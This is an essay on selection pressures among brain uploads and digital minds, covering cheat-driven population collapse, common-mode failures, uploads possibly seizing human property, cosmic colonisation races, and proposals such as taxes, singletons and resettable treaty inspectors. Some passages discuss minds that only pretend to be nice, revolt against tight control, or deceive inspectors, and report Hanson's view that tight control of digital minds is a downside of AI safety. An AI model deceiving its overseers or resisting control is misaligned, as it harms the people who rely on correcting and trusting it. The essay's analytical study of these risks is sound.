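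Hitchhiking could also occur among uploads copied as whole files, even without mutations. An employer who made a million copies of the best accountant would copy her bad temper too. If a lineage dropped its safeguards on self-editing and was the first to find a profitable edit, its lack of safeguards would spread with the edit. Recombining parts of different minds could separate the good trait from the bad one, which is one of the advantages biologists attribute to sex.

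A high mutation rate is less useful once a population has acquired most of the easy improvements. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, by Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues, explains the history of the mutation rate in one of Lenski's populations as a tension between adapting and accumulating harmful mutations. The experiment's website, The LTEE, suggests that a very high rate is likely to come down in stages. Halving a rate 100 times the original would remove half of the harm it causes, but the bacterium would still produce 50 times as many helpful mutations as one with the original rate.

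The mutation rate might also keep climbing. A second repair defect could hitchhike on another helpful mutation, then a third, until the mutations did more harm than selection could offset. Sniegowski proposed testing this with strains that already had one or two defects, to see whether very high rates reduce fitness or cause extinction. He also calls the link between high mutation rates and extinction controversial, partly because the original theory assumed an infinite population, which cannot die out. Lenski's populations have survived so far, including those with faulty repair.

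### Cheats that bring down a population

*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium that survives famine by cooperating. When food runs out, many thousands of cells gather into a mound. Some become tough spores that can last until food returns, and many of the rest die. Certain mutants make few or no spores by themselves, but when mixed with normal cells they produce more than their share of the spores.

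Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003), in *Competitive Fates of Bacterial Social Parasites*, mixed cheating strains with normal bacteria and put the mixtures through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. The result depended on the strain. Some cheats became common and did the population little harm, while others persisted only after a severe population crash. In some mixtures the cheats died out and the normal bacteria survived. In others, the cheats became so common that hardly any cells were left to make spores, and the whole population died.

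Selection can favour a trait like this because a variant spreads by doing better than the others alive at the same time and place. If a cheat halves everyone's survival, its share of the population stays the same, and any advantage that only the cheat gets makes that share grow.

A hypothetical population has room for a million members and starts with 1% cheats. Each cycle, a cheat leaves 1.5 times as many descendants as a cooperator. The population's size is multiplied each cycle by twice the cooperators' share, up to the limit of a million, so it shrinks whenever cheats are in the majority.

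| Cycle | Cheats' share | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 21% | 1,000,000 |
| 12 | 57% | 1,000,000 |
| 14 | 75% | about 584,000 |
| 16 | 87% | about 109,000 |
| 18 | 94% | about 5,200 |
| 20 | 97% | about 56 |
| 22 | 99% | less than one |

The population is still full at cycle 12 and gone by cycle 22. Someone counting only the members would see no sign of trouble until cheats were already in the majority. Cooperating is never an advantage, even when only 56 members are left.

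Selection works against minds in pleasure loops from the start, but it favors cheats until the population collapses. An upload lineage would be a cheat if it prospered by neglecting something that all lineages needed, such as maintaining the power supply.

Tierra's hosts escaped this fate because they could reproduce without parasites, so a shortage of hosts hurt the parasites first. Cheats and cooperators in the invented population depend on the same effort, so they die out together. If the population were divided into isolated groups, those overrun by cheats would die, and those without cheats could send out colonists to replace them. A single population that shared everything would have no other groups to replace it.

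### Rescue from a harsher environment

Fast evolution can also save a population. In what biologists call evolutionary rescue, a population on course to die out in a new environment recovers because resistant variants multiply in time. In *Evolutionary Rescue Can Prevent Extinction Following Environmental Change*, Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez (2009) moved populations of yeast into water salty enough to kill off the ancestral strain. The populations shrank at first, but some then recovered, and large ones were much more likely to recover than small ones.

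Population size matters because at least one individual must already be resistant or become resistant in time. If one individual in a million is resistant, a population of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a population of ten million is almost certain to. If resistance arises by mutation, a mutation rate 100 times as high would raise the chance for the population of 10,000 to about 63%.

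*Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* describes an experiment in which researchers grew 20 lines of *E. coli* in alcohol for about two years, or more than 500 generations. They began at 5%, which is close to lethal, and raised the concentration as the bacteria adapted. Eight lines came to tolerate 7% or more, while the other 12 repeatedly died out and never got past 6%. The mutation rate seems to have made the difference. The researchers concluded that adapting to such severe stress depended on hypermutation, meaning a greatly raised mutation rate. Hypermutation might eventually ruin a population in comfortable conditions, but it allowed some of these lines to survive.

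Another laboratory experiment, reported in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, compared bacteria with different mutation rates and found that high rates limited adaptation. Ray's programs likewise adapted fastest at a mutation rate just below those that often killed them.

Evolutionary rescue saves a population but loses most of its members and their traits. If one individual in a million survives the alcohol, the whole later population descends from it, and its other traits spread along with the one that let it survive, which is called hitchhiking. A population of uploads that survived a catastrophe this way might be healthy and numerous but descended from a handful of people whom nobody would have chosen to found it.

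### What depends on blind mutation

Several of these results need only copying, competition and some lasting differences between the competitors. They include the loss of abilities that no longer give an advantage, the spread of parasites and cheats, and the hitchhiking of bad traits on good ones. Error-free copying would not protect uploads from these changes, since the uploads would still differ in other ways. Intelligence might even speed the changes up. Tierra's first parasites arose only after a particular bit changed by accident, but an upload could notice that another lineage's training methods were useful and steal them the same day.

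Other results depend on mutations being random and mostly harmful. Without such mutations, programs would not die out at high mutation rates, robust programs would not beat fast ones for the reason they do in Avida, and faulty DNA repair would not produce beneficial mutations that help it spread. Uploads could avoid much of this by checking every copy and trying each edit on a single mind before spreading it. Tests could still miss some harms. For example, an edit that raised output in a six-minute trial would pass even if it made people cruel after thirty years.

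Bacteria also have no foresight and cannot make contracts. Uploads could see a collapse coming at cycle 8, when the cheats were still a minority, but foresight alone would not prevent it. In a population of a million, a single cheat who reformed would give up her whole advantage and raise the cooperators' share by only a millionth. She would have a reason to reform only if enough others did too, and an enforceable agreement could assure her that they would. None of the laboratory populations could make such an agreement, so their collapses are poor evidence of how often uploads would collapse.

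The other big difference is that uploads could keep backups of themselves and decide when to restore them. In the RNA experiment, Mills and colleagues controlled the backups. They kept frozen samples from every stage and could grow any of them again. But a restored population of uploads would face the same conditions that ruined the last one. If someone put the original virus back into Spiegelman's test tubes, it would probably lose its genes again within a day, unless the experimenter also changed which traits the conditions favored.

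## How the speed of uploads bears on survival

Whether speed would help survival depends partly on what we want to survive: biological humans, a particular lineage of uploads, human values, or civilisation, meaning a society that can keep its machines running and pass on what it knows. Any of these can last without the others. A lineage could have a trillion members who care about nothing its founder loved. Civilisation could continue after the last biological human had died, and so would human values if uploads still held them. A failure in the computer centres could wipe out every upload and leave the humans poorer but alive. A lineage can also survive a disaster that kills most of its members, like the superorganism in Shulman's war that loses 90% of its population and rebuilds.

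Uploads could think fast, be copied fast or undergo fast selection. Fast thinking gives them more subjective time before something happens in the physical world. At a thousand times human speed, three days' warning of a flood would feel like eight years. The uploads could plan the evacuation of their computer centre in great detail, but an hour spent waiting for a crane to lift a generator would feel like six weeks. Fast copying lets a population replace its losses quickly, but it can also spread a mistake quickly. Fast selection quickly changes which kinds of mind are common. Fast thinking and fast copying don't necessarily lead to fast selection, since a company could make a million copies of one archived mind every morning and delete them all every night without causing any selection.

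### Caplan's calculation

Hanson expects biological humans to start the upload era owning almost everything, because the new economy would grow out of theirs. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson hopes they could live like retirees, on income from real estate, shares, bonds and patents. Workers today don't kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because workers have personal ties to pensioners. Workers also expect to retire, whereas uploads would not expect to become biological. But Hanson points out that retired uploads would be vulnerable in much the same way, so uploads who shared a legal system with humans might be reluctant to rob the humans.

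Caplan's objection is that uploads would have a great many chances to change their minds. Suppose each generation of uploads has only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. If 100 generations pass in a calendar year, then:

chance of seizure within a year = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Over two years, the longest Hanson expects the era to last, the chance is 63%. Caplan argues that this follows from Hanson's scenario, but he doesn't predict it himself, because he expects owners to choose docile uploads who wouldn't threaten anyone. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and could say little about what would happen after the era ended. On Bet On It, Caplan asked again whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

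Caplan's arithmetic is right, but his answer depends heavily on his assumptions. He doesn't say how long a generation is. If uploads ran at a thousand times human speed and went through 100 generations a year, each generation would last ten subjective years, which is short. He also treats the generations as independent and the risk as constant.

| Assumption | Chance of seizure within a year |
|---|---|
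| 100 generations, 0.5% risk in each | 39% |
| 40 generations of 25 subjective years, 0.5% risk in each | 18% |
| 100 generations, risk starts at 0.5% and halves every ten generations | just under 10% |
| 100 generations, risk starts at 0.5% and grows by 2% of itself each generation | 79% |
| 100 generations, 5% chance that the law is too weak and the risk is 10% in each; otherwise no risk | 5% |

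The last row has the same 0.5% risk in the first generation as Caplan's version, but the yearly risk is an eighth as large. Whatever stops one generation from robbing humans, such as courts that uploads themselves need, would probably stop the next one too, so the risks are probably not independent, as they would be if each generation decided afresh. If Hanson is right about shared law, the risk should be closer to the last row than the first.

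There are also reasons to expect the risk to rise. The first uploads would have human brothers and sisters, but later generations might know humans only from history. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that after enough selection, digital minds that only pretended to be nice to humans would outcompete those that really were, because the kind ones would pass up opportunities to take human property. Archives could slow this down. An upload freshly copied from the original scan would remember her human sister as well as the first upload did, and after 100 generations the sister would be only a year older.

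Speed also makes it harder for humans and uploads to share a legal system. A human judge who took a week to decide a case would keep fast uploads waiting for 19 years, so uploads would want their own courts, whose proceedings humans could hardly follow. Humans might not control the economy even if they owned it. When a commenter on Econlib suggested that humans would be in charge of uploads from the beginning, Hanson asked him to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies.

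A legal system can also survive the robbery of one group. Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290 and took their houses, and English property law stayed in force for everyone else. Humans would be safer if their wealth were hard to separate from uploads' wealth. If a pension fund held the savings of both, uploads could not take the human share without showing every retired upload that the fund was unsafe.

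Humans could also lose out without any theft. Another commenter in the same discussion thought digital minds would need far fewer resources than biological ones, so market forces could drive humans to extinction even if nobody wanted to exterminate them. If the rent on farmland doubled every month along with the economy, it would be 4,096 times as high after a year. People whose shares grew at the same rate could still afford to eat, but those with a fixed pension, or with only their labour to sell, could not. The shared law in Hanson's argument would therefore do little to protect humans who own nothing.

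The participants also disagreed about what to infer from history. One side pointed out that farmers did not exterminate all foragers, and that industrial societies have not exterminated traditional farmers. The other replied that foragers survived mainly in places that farmers could not easily reach or did not value. Uploads could settle in space, so they might leave much of the Earth alone for a while, but rapid growth would eventually make almost any land worth having.

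### Copies that fail together

Backups make uploads much more likely to survive. If a lineage keeps copies at three sites, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. But the risks are independent only for dangers such as fire. A fault in the mind itself would be present at every site.

Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The computer security expert Dan Geer, writing on Lawfare, quotes a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that a design fault can make redundant copies of the same software fail under identical conditions. He thinks only a monoculture, a population of near-identical systems, can fail on the scale of the whole internet. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, compares this risk to the Irish potato famine of 1845–9, when a single rot destroyed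 genetically identical potatoes. Farmers in South America traditionally grew many varieties, each adapted to its own soil and climate.

Biologists have tested this idea well beyond potatoes. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies and found that diversity protects populations, though the amount of protection varies widely between settings. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* gives the usual explanation that a parasite adapted to one type of host spreads poorly among others. It also notes that Gibson and Nguyen found no statistically significant link between diversity and the size of epidemics. The evidence that diversity reduces infection is therefore better than the evidence that it prevents catastrophes.

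An attacker might infect uploads with an argument or a confidence trick as well as with malicious code. Suppose someone steals a copy of an uploaded banker. The thief can try a million times to talk her into making a payment, restoring the copy after each refusal. A script that eventually works will probably work on every other copy in a similar state. Human swindlers can't practise like this, because a victim remembers the first attempt and nobody else is exactly like that victim. Copies that an operator resets every day would be almost ideal targets, though years of separate experience would make copies harder to fool all at once.

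Variety between lineages may not help if each lineage does a different job. Suppose civilisation needs 100 kinds of specialist, a different lineage supplies each kind, and each lineage has a 1% chance per year of a fault that disables every copy. The chance of losing at least one essential profession is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63% a year. With two unrelated lineages in every profession, the chance of losing both in any profession falls to about 1% a year. Hanson's economy might provide this backup by itself, since he expects wages to be high enough for at least two uploads to compete for each job. But if competition reduced the two to one, people might not notice the extra risk until a fault appeared.

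A failure in a small share of computers can do widespread damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals, with a faulty update to software meant to protect them. Resilient Cyber's *Systemic Concentrated Cyber Risks* reports that the failure affected only about 1% of Windows devices but caused an estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses.

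The analyst Gartenberg doubts that sameness is the main problem. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, he blames popularity and interconnection instead, and says that Macintosh computers had plenty of viruses when they were more common. He is probably right that attackers would go after every large lineage, but an attack that works on only one of ten leaves the other nine working. His point about interconnection is stronger, because failures can spread between very different lineages if they depend on each other, as the example of the 100 professions shows.

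Different minds could also share the software that runs them. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour developing brain emulation with open methods and open-source code. They think openness would make emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Open code would let more people look for faults, but if everyone adopted the same free program, an undetected fault could stop ten thousand unrelated lineages at once.

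Harmful changes are worst when their effects take a long time to appear. Suppose an edit makes uploads more productive but paranoid after thirty subjective years. At a thousand times human speed, the first symptoms appear after 11 days. If operators start with a thousand edited copies and double the number every day, they will have about two million by then. Faster copying would make this worse, but faster thinking would make the symptoms appear sooner. At ten thousand times human speed, they would appear after about 26 hours, when there were only a little over two thousand edited copies.

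An operator could also use speed to test an edited mind, by running one copy far ahead of the rest and making no more copies until it had lived for thirty subjective years. But a competitor who skipped the test would gain an 11-day lead. If a harmful edit spread anyway, a varied population might recover through evolutionary rescue, as some yeast populations do, because its unaffected members could multiply, whereas a population of identical copies would have no unaffected members.

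### Whether faster selection could repair a culture

Even healthy uploads could live in a failing culture. Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, published on Overcoming Bias, argues that humanity already has this problem and that digital minds might solve it. It is about norms and status markers rather than songs or technology. One family can try a new stove, but it can't easily try a new idea of what makes a person respectable while its neighbours keep the old one. Selection can therefore improve such norms only when whole cultures compete.

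Hanson thinks this process has broken down over the last few centuries. Cultures now change faster from within, there are fewer distinct ones, and they rarely die out when they adopt harmful norms. He sees falling fertility as one result. If it continues, he expects the population to shrink and innovation to slow to a stop. Before that happens, he expects humanity to make about as much further progress as it would have made in a bit over half a century at earlier rates. Digital minds could solve the shortage of people, but their cultures might drift just as badly.

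Hanson thinks selection would probably be much stronger among uploads, because at subsistence wages a culture with bad norms could succumb to poverty or war. Cultural variety could rise or fall. Cheap communication and large cities would push uploads towards a single world culture, while different groups might handle the transition from biological life differently. Signal delays would also help preserve variety among fast uploads, even on Earth, where a reply from the other side of the planet would take more than two subjective minutes at a thousand times human speed. If digital minds inherit our mixture of caution and admiration for people who change society, he sees no reason for their natural rate of internal drift to be very different relative to their faster pace of life.

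It is less clear that selection among cultures would be fast enough. If the era lasts two calendar years, or 2,000 subjective years, and a failing culture lasts 200 subjective years before a rival replaces it, there is time for ten rounds of selection among cultures. A culture with a 20% advantage per round would then improve its odds about sixfold. If individual copies were replaced every calendar day, the same two years would allow 730 rounds of selection among them, and a 1% advantage per round would improve a variant's odds about 1,400-fold. Uploads who prospered at their culture's expense, like the cheating bacteria, could therefore take over long before competition between cultures stopped them.

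If stronger selection worked as Hanson hopes, it would favour cultures that keep their members alive and multiplying. That would help civilisation survive, but it might not preserve what people value. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked why anyone should prefer life at subsistence in a highly adaptive culture to a richer life in a slightly maladaptive one. The reply was that nobody knows how to stay only slightly maladaptive. This is a fair point if the drift away from adaptive norms has no natural limit, but Hanson says only that a net drift in that direction is plausible, not obvious.

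Hanson also worries that humans might control digital minds so tightly that these minds could not form their own cultures. Humans and digital minds would then keep drifting together until the digital minds revolted, which might go badly for the humans. He calls this a neglected downside of efforts to make AI safe. He would instead let digital minds change their values in roughly the ways and to the degree that biological humans would have changed theirs without digital minds, even though digital minds' cultures would change faster.

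A commenter objected that biological descendants can invent only the cultures a human mind can invent, while digital minds have no such limit. The reply was that the range of human values is "plenty terrifying enough". The objection is weak for newly made uploads, since they would have human minds. It becomes much stronger once people can edit minds, because an edit could remove an emotion that every human culture has relied on. Hanson's standard would then be hard to apply, because nobody can observe how biological humans would have changed over the next thousand years, and they might have learned to edit their own brains.

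Speed also matters because, even if uploads reached the same values as humans would have, only sooner, people who object to those values would still be alive. A person born in 1000 never had to live with the values of 2000. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than humans, a person living alongside them might see that much change within a year, and by then the uploads might control her food supply. She could accept their values more easily if her survival did not depend on them.

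### The race for unclaimed stars

As Bostrom argues, expanding into space would not end competition for hardware, because even expansion at the speed of light could not keep up with unrestricted copying. The volume within reach grows with the cube of elapsed time. After 1,000 years of expansion, doubling that volume takes another 260 years, and after a million years it takes another 260,000. A population that doubles at regular intervals does not slow down in this way. The following table starts 1,000 years into the expansion and assumes that matter is spread evenly and that the population doubles only once a century, about half as fast as the human population grew between 1974 and 2022.

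| Years since expansion began | Resources within reach | Population | Resources per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 3.4 | 32 | about 1/9 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1,024 | 1/128 |
| 3,000 | 27 | about 1 million | about 1/39,000 |

The population could not keep growing like this, because it would run out of matter. Copying would have to slow down, and only the colonists who reached new stars first would have room to multiply freely.

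Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what this would do to the colonists. A colony grows at a star, launches "seeds" towards others and leaves each new star to whoever arrives first, since no one can enforce property rights there. Suppose each colony launches N seeds and one in A survives to found another. The average number of new colonies is then:

G = N / A

If G were greater than 1 at the frontier, some colonists could move ahead of everyone else by launching sooner or sending their seeds further. They would found fewer colonies but still replace themselves. Others could then overtake them in the same way, until G fell to 1. A colony at the very front would therefore use everything it had grown to launch perhaps a million seeds, of which on average one would survive.

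Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind would still have preferences shaped by the race, so they would try to catch up instead of building something that lasts. Some form of civilisation would survive, but it would have little time for anything except spreading. Hanson acknowledges that he leaves out slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might make better use of what remained.

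Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates how expensive speed could become. If colonists turn a fraction f of their mass into probes and convert the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes' speed is:

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Turning 10% of the mass into probes gives 99.5% of light speed. Turning only 1% into probes gives 99.995%, so the colonists give up nine-tenths of their probes to go half a per cent faster. Over a billion light years, those faster probes would arrive about five million years earlier, which would be enough to claim the destination.

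But Sandberg's colonists would make much longer jumps than Hanson's, and so would go through far fewer generations. A 0.1% advantage per jump would improve a lineage's odds about 22,000-fold over 10,000 short jumps, but by only half a per cent over five long ones. Selection would therefore have much less opportunity to change the colonists' values. The outcome would depend more on who started with the most resources, since Sandberg finds that the richer of two groups can aim at all the same targets and get there first. A poorer group's best chance might be to launch early and in secret.

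Good colonists might also lose very little by keeping their values. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) estimates that instructions to create happy lives after the race might slow a probe by only one part in a trillion, because the probe already has to carry vast amounts of technical information. After ten billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Even that lag would eventually matter in an infinite universe, but the expansion of space leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. In a comment that is evidently his, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share of the unburned resources, but added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

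Colonists could not recover by patience what they had already burned in the race, and how much they burn depends on whether they can agree to go more slowly. Hanson (2008) writes that the behaviour of our descendants at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. An agreement would be hard to enforce after departure. In a mailing-list post from March 1998, Hanson explained that if some colonists slipped ahead of the rest, the resources needed to catch them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Any limit on the race would therefore have to be in force before the first ships left.

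## Proposals for controlling selection among uploads

Limiting a space race is one way people could decide in advance which kinds of upload will prosper. Bostrom argues that if competition is heading toward a terrible outcome, only taking control of it can save what we value. He rejects the view that the winners would deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but that wouldn't make it a good outcome. He also rejects fatalism, because no law of nature stops the creatures that evolution produced from interfering with it. They would have to act together, since anyone who held back alone would lose ground to those who didn't.

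He sees two ways to interfere. People could prevent unwanted kinds of mind from arising, or they could change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents, who are conscious and do some things for their own sake, leave as many copies as anyone else.

### Preventing unwanted minds

Even with perfect copying, minds would change unpredictably as they learned, matured and borrowed modules from one another. An upload who loved games at age 30 might care only about output by age 300. To prevent such changes, an authority might have to forbid self-improvement, personal experiments and social reform. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

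Even that would come too late, because some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to get ahead. If one founder in 10,000 were like this and had a 1% advantage per round of copying, that founder's lineage would make up half the population after about 926 rounds, or two and a half years at a round a day. Choosing founders carefully would help only if nobody else could scan a brain, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make the ambitious people disappear. He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter" as a complete solution. It may still be worthwhile where a harm is specific and easy to prevent, for example through a law against building powerful minds that are hostile to human values.

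### Taxing some minds and subsidising others

The alternative is to change the fitness function, the rule that relates each kind of mind to the number of copies it leaves. Laws and customs already affect that number. Bostrom thinks it is misleading to describe his proposal as helping the weak, because the way a society works partly determines who is strong.

A government could ban outsourcing of mental functions, but it would lose everything that outsourcing produces. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people still outsource the tasks where it helps most. If self-reliant uploads earned $1.00 an hour and outsourcers earned $1.10, competition without a tax would push the rent for hardware towards $1.10, and the self-reliant would go broke. The government could tax the outsourcers and give the money to the self-reliant until both had the same hourly income.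 The tax rate needed depends on how common outsourcers are.

| Outsourcers' share of hours worked | Tax per hour | Subsidy per hour | What both kinds keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 cents | 1 cent | $1.01 |
| 50% | 5 cents | 5 cents | $1.05 |
| 90% | 1 cent | 9 cents | $1.09 |

Under a ban, everyone would earn $1.00. In every row, the tax leaves both kinds better off than a ban would, but the government would have to keep adjusting it. For example, if outsourcers learned to earn $1.20, the old rates would no longer protect anyone.

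The government would also have to know which minds to subsidise. An upload could pretend to love music to collect the subsidy of nine cents an hour, and Hanson warns that selection favours whoever is best at winning an authority's approval. Inspectors might be able to examine an upload's file, but nobody yet knows what they should look for, especially if the subsidy depends on being conscious.

Bostrom does not want to eliminate every mind that lacks eudaemonic traits, since many would be harmless and some would be useful, as other species are to us. He measures success by the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, not by their share. If unfeeling robots made an economy a hundred times larger and left eudaemonic agents with a tenth of it, those agents would hold ten times as much as the whole economy did before. He would ban outright only the most dangerous types, such as minds with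 psychopathic tendencies.

### Why the market might not be enough

People who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them, just as people who value concerts buy tickets. Governments don't normally tax investment to encourage consumption, so it isn't obvious why they should here. Bostrom gives three reasons for doing so.

Eudaemonic agents face two dangers in any case. More productive agents might take their property or reach unclaimed stars first, and the eudaemonic agents' own values might change over time.

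His remaining reason would apply even if everyone were honest and no one's values changed. A million people might all want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future. If each dollar given to a conservation fund produced five dollars' worth of satisfaction, spread equally among them, the donor would get back a two-thousandth of a cent's worth. Most would spend the dollar on something else and hope that others donated. The fund would stay empty, although everyone would have preferred that all contribute. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and the usual answer is taxation.

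### Why one country could not do it alone

A tax on outsourcing would stop selection among minds inside the country that imposed it, but selection would resume between countries, because that country would have to compete with others that had no such tax. In the economy where outsourcers work half the hours, average earnings are $1.05 an hour. A neighbour where everyone outsourced would average $1.10, nearly 5% more. If the neighbour's output also grew by that much more in each round, its share of the two countries' combined output would rise from half to 95% in about 63 rounds.

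Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no competitors. He adds that the damage might begin well before any country fell behind, because a government that expected to lose might immediately cut its subsidies to stay competitive.

Bostrom allows one exception, which is that a permanent alliance might protect some eudaemonic agents in a war over resources. Uploads might be able to permanently fix their motivations and let others scan their minds to confirm it. Coalitions would then compete to recruit uncommitted minds, and the winners could never betray the eudaemonic agents who had joined them.

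Seeking safety through war would be dangerous, because the war might kill everyone and a eudaemonic agent who joined the losing side would have no protection. The winning alliance could enforce its laws everywhere, which would effectively make it a singleton. Bostrom would prefer to create a singleton without a war.

His definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce. A singleton could leave its citizens free to live very differently from one another, and intervene only when something threatened its constitution.

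Enforcing laws between stars would be harder. Bostrom suggests sending only colonists who deeply want to obey the basic laws and to create only successors who share that desire. Each generation would test the next more strictly than it was tested itself. If the chance of failure were 1% in every generation, a line of colonies would have a 63% chance of failing within 100 generations. If the chance started at 1% and halved with each generation, the total risk would never exceed about 2%. The singleton could also postpone expansion until it had good enough tests.

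### Assadi's three conditions

Several things would have to go wrong for competition to produce a future that almost nobody would have chosen. According to Assadi, a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent it.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to forbid profitable practices that people would later regret. States have tended to grow throughout history, but none has ruled the whole world. A world government might come from a voluntary transfer of power or from conquest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. A country that started at 15% and outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain would reach only about 76%, though this might well be enough for conquest.

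Groups can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their own numbers in the 1970s and divided the fishing ground into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day so that everybody had a turn at the best ones, and policed the system themselves. Governments similarly agreed to restrict CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries could strengthen such agreements by paying large deposits in advance, which they would lose if they cheated. Uploads would find cheating harder to detect than the fishers did, because a boat in the wrong place is visible but nobody outside a computer centre can see how many copies are running in it.

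If defence were much easier than attack, a community could ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance may eventually protect whole civilisations, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. A community hoping for this protection would have to stay competitive until then without losing its values, which requires the kind of patience Christiano describes.

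Assadi's list seems more permissive than the claim that only a singleton will do, in large part because Assadi and Bostrom use different terms. Assadi would call a lasting agreement among all the leading powers coordination, while Bostrom would call it a singleton. They differ more clearly over defence, since invulnerable communities would need no common authority.

Anyone willing to put probabilities on these conditions can calculate a minimum chance of an evolutionary future:

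P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If each condition has a 30% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones fail, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. To get this below 5%, someone would have to consider each condition more than 63% likely. Assadi wants to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility, and does not defend any particular numbers.

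The calculation assumes that only these three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. It gives only a minimum because a world government might collapse, or encourage the competition it could have stopped. If there were still a 20% chance of an evolutionary future when one of the conditions held, the total would rise from 34% to 47%. The figures also assume that humanity survives and keeps control long enough for competition to produce that future. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the minimum falls to 31%.

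The condition "given that the earlier ones fail" also affects the estimates. If deep distrust kept the world's powers from forming a world government, they would probably be bad at keeping treaties too. Someone might then put the three chances at 30%, 20% and 10%, which raises the minimum to 50%.

### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Treaties between rivals often fail over inspection. An inspector who can look everywhere for violations can also collect the information needed for an attack, so countries keep inspectors out of the places that matter most. Shulman thinks uploads could solve this problem.

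Each party to a treaty would supply copies of an upload it trusted, and the copies would work in joint inspection teams. They would run inside an open-source program that all parties had checked and that protected them from tampering. All team members would see the same camera feeds and other data, and each could alert the outside world independently. Their messages would be short and public, which would leave little room for coded secrets. The operators would regularly restore the inspectors to saved states, erasing what they had learned. A country could then let them examine everything, since they could use what they saw only to report a violation.

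The same forgetting would make it harder for the inspectors to notice gradual changes. A laboratory that expanded by 1% a week might look normal to every new copy. The inspectors could keep records inside the sealed program, but somebody would have to protect them for as long as the treaty lasted. A cheat could also practise deceiving the inspectors on a stolen copy.

Open code does not give complete protection either. Assadi cites a programming contest whose entrants had to hide malicious code where expert readers would miss it. In 2015 the task was to write a program for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning entry could make an object with only a little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

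Artificial intelligence might enforce treaties instead. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on what could fix the course of the distant future, describes a scheme in which two countries would give all their military and police machines the goal of upholding an agreement. If they worried that the machines' goals had changed, they could reload the original version and compare its judgments with those of the current one. Each country would still have to confirm that the other's machines had this goal, which would take a much better understanding of such systems than anyone has now.

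### How many violators a society can tolerate

Rules that nobody could ever break would need extremely intrusive inspection. McCluskey suggests that uploads might instead let violators control 1% or 2% of the universe and suppress them only when they became more common. Most laws already work this way. Governments punish drunk drivers without banning alcohol, and they try to keep crime at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it. He also considers letting a whole region, such as a planet, run any software it liked while inspectors checked only what left it. He admits, however, that the record of computer security is discouraging for anyone who wants guarantees.

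The time available to act would depend on the violators' advantage. In the table, violators start at 1% of the population. The table also gives the share of violators that an authority would have to remove each round to stop them from spreading.

| Advantage per round | Rounds from 1% to half | At a day a round | Share to remove each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | about 12.6 years | 0.1% |
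| 1% | about 460 | about 15 months | 1% |
| 10% | about 48 | about 7 weeks | 9% |
| 130% | between 5 and 6 | under a week | 57% |

McCluskey expects edits to existing uploads to bring only small improvements, which would give the fastest uploads plenty of time to respond. The first three rows support him. An authority that missed 90% of violators in each round could still barely contain a variant with a 10% advantage. Detection need not be difficult if inspectors know what to look for. A random sample of 500 uploads has a 99% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

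The last row is more worrying. In it, the violators work 2.3 times as productively as everyone else, as copies kept permanently at their peak might, and they become a majority in less than a week. Police running at a thousand times human speed would have about fifteen subjective years to respond, but a human parliament might not meet in that time. McCluskey also makes an exception for the case where uploading itself destroys something valuable. Uploads would then multiply so much faster than biological people that waiting until they reached 1% would be too late.

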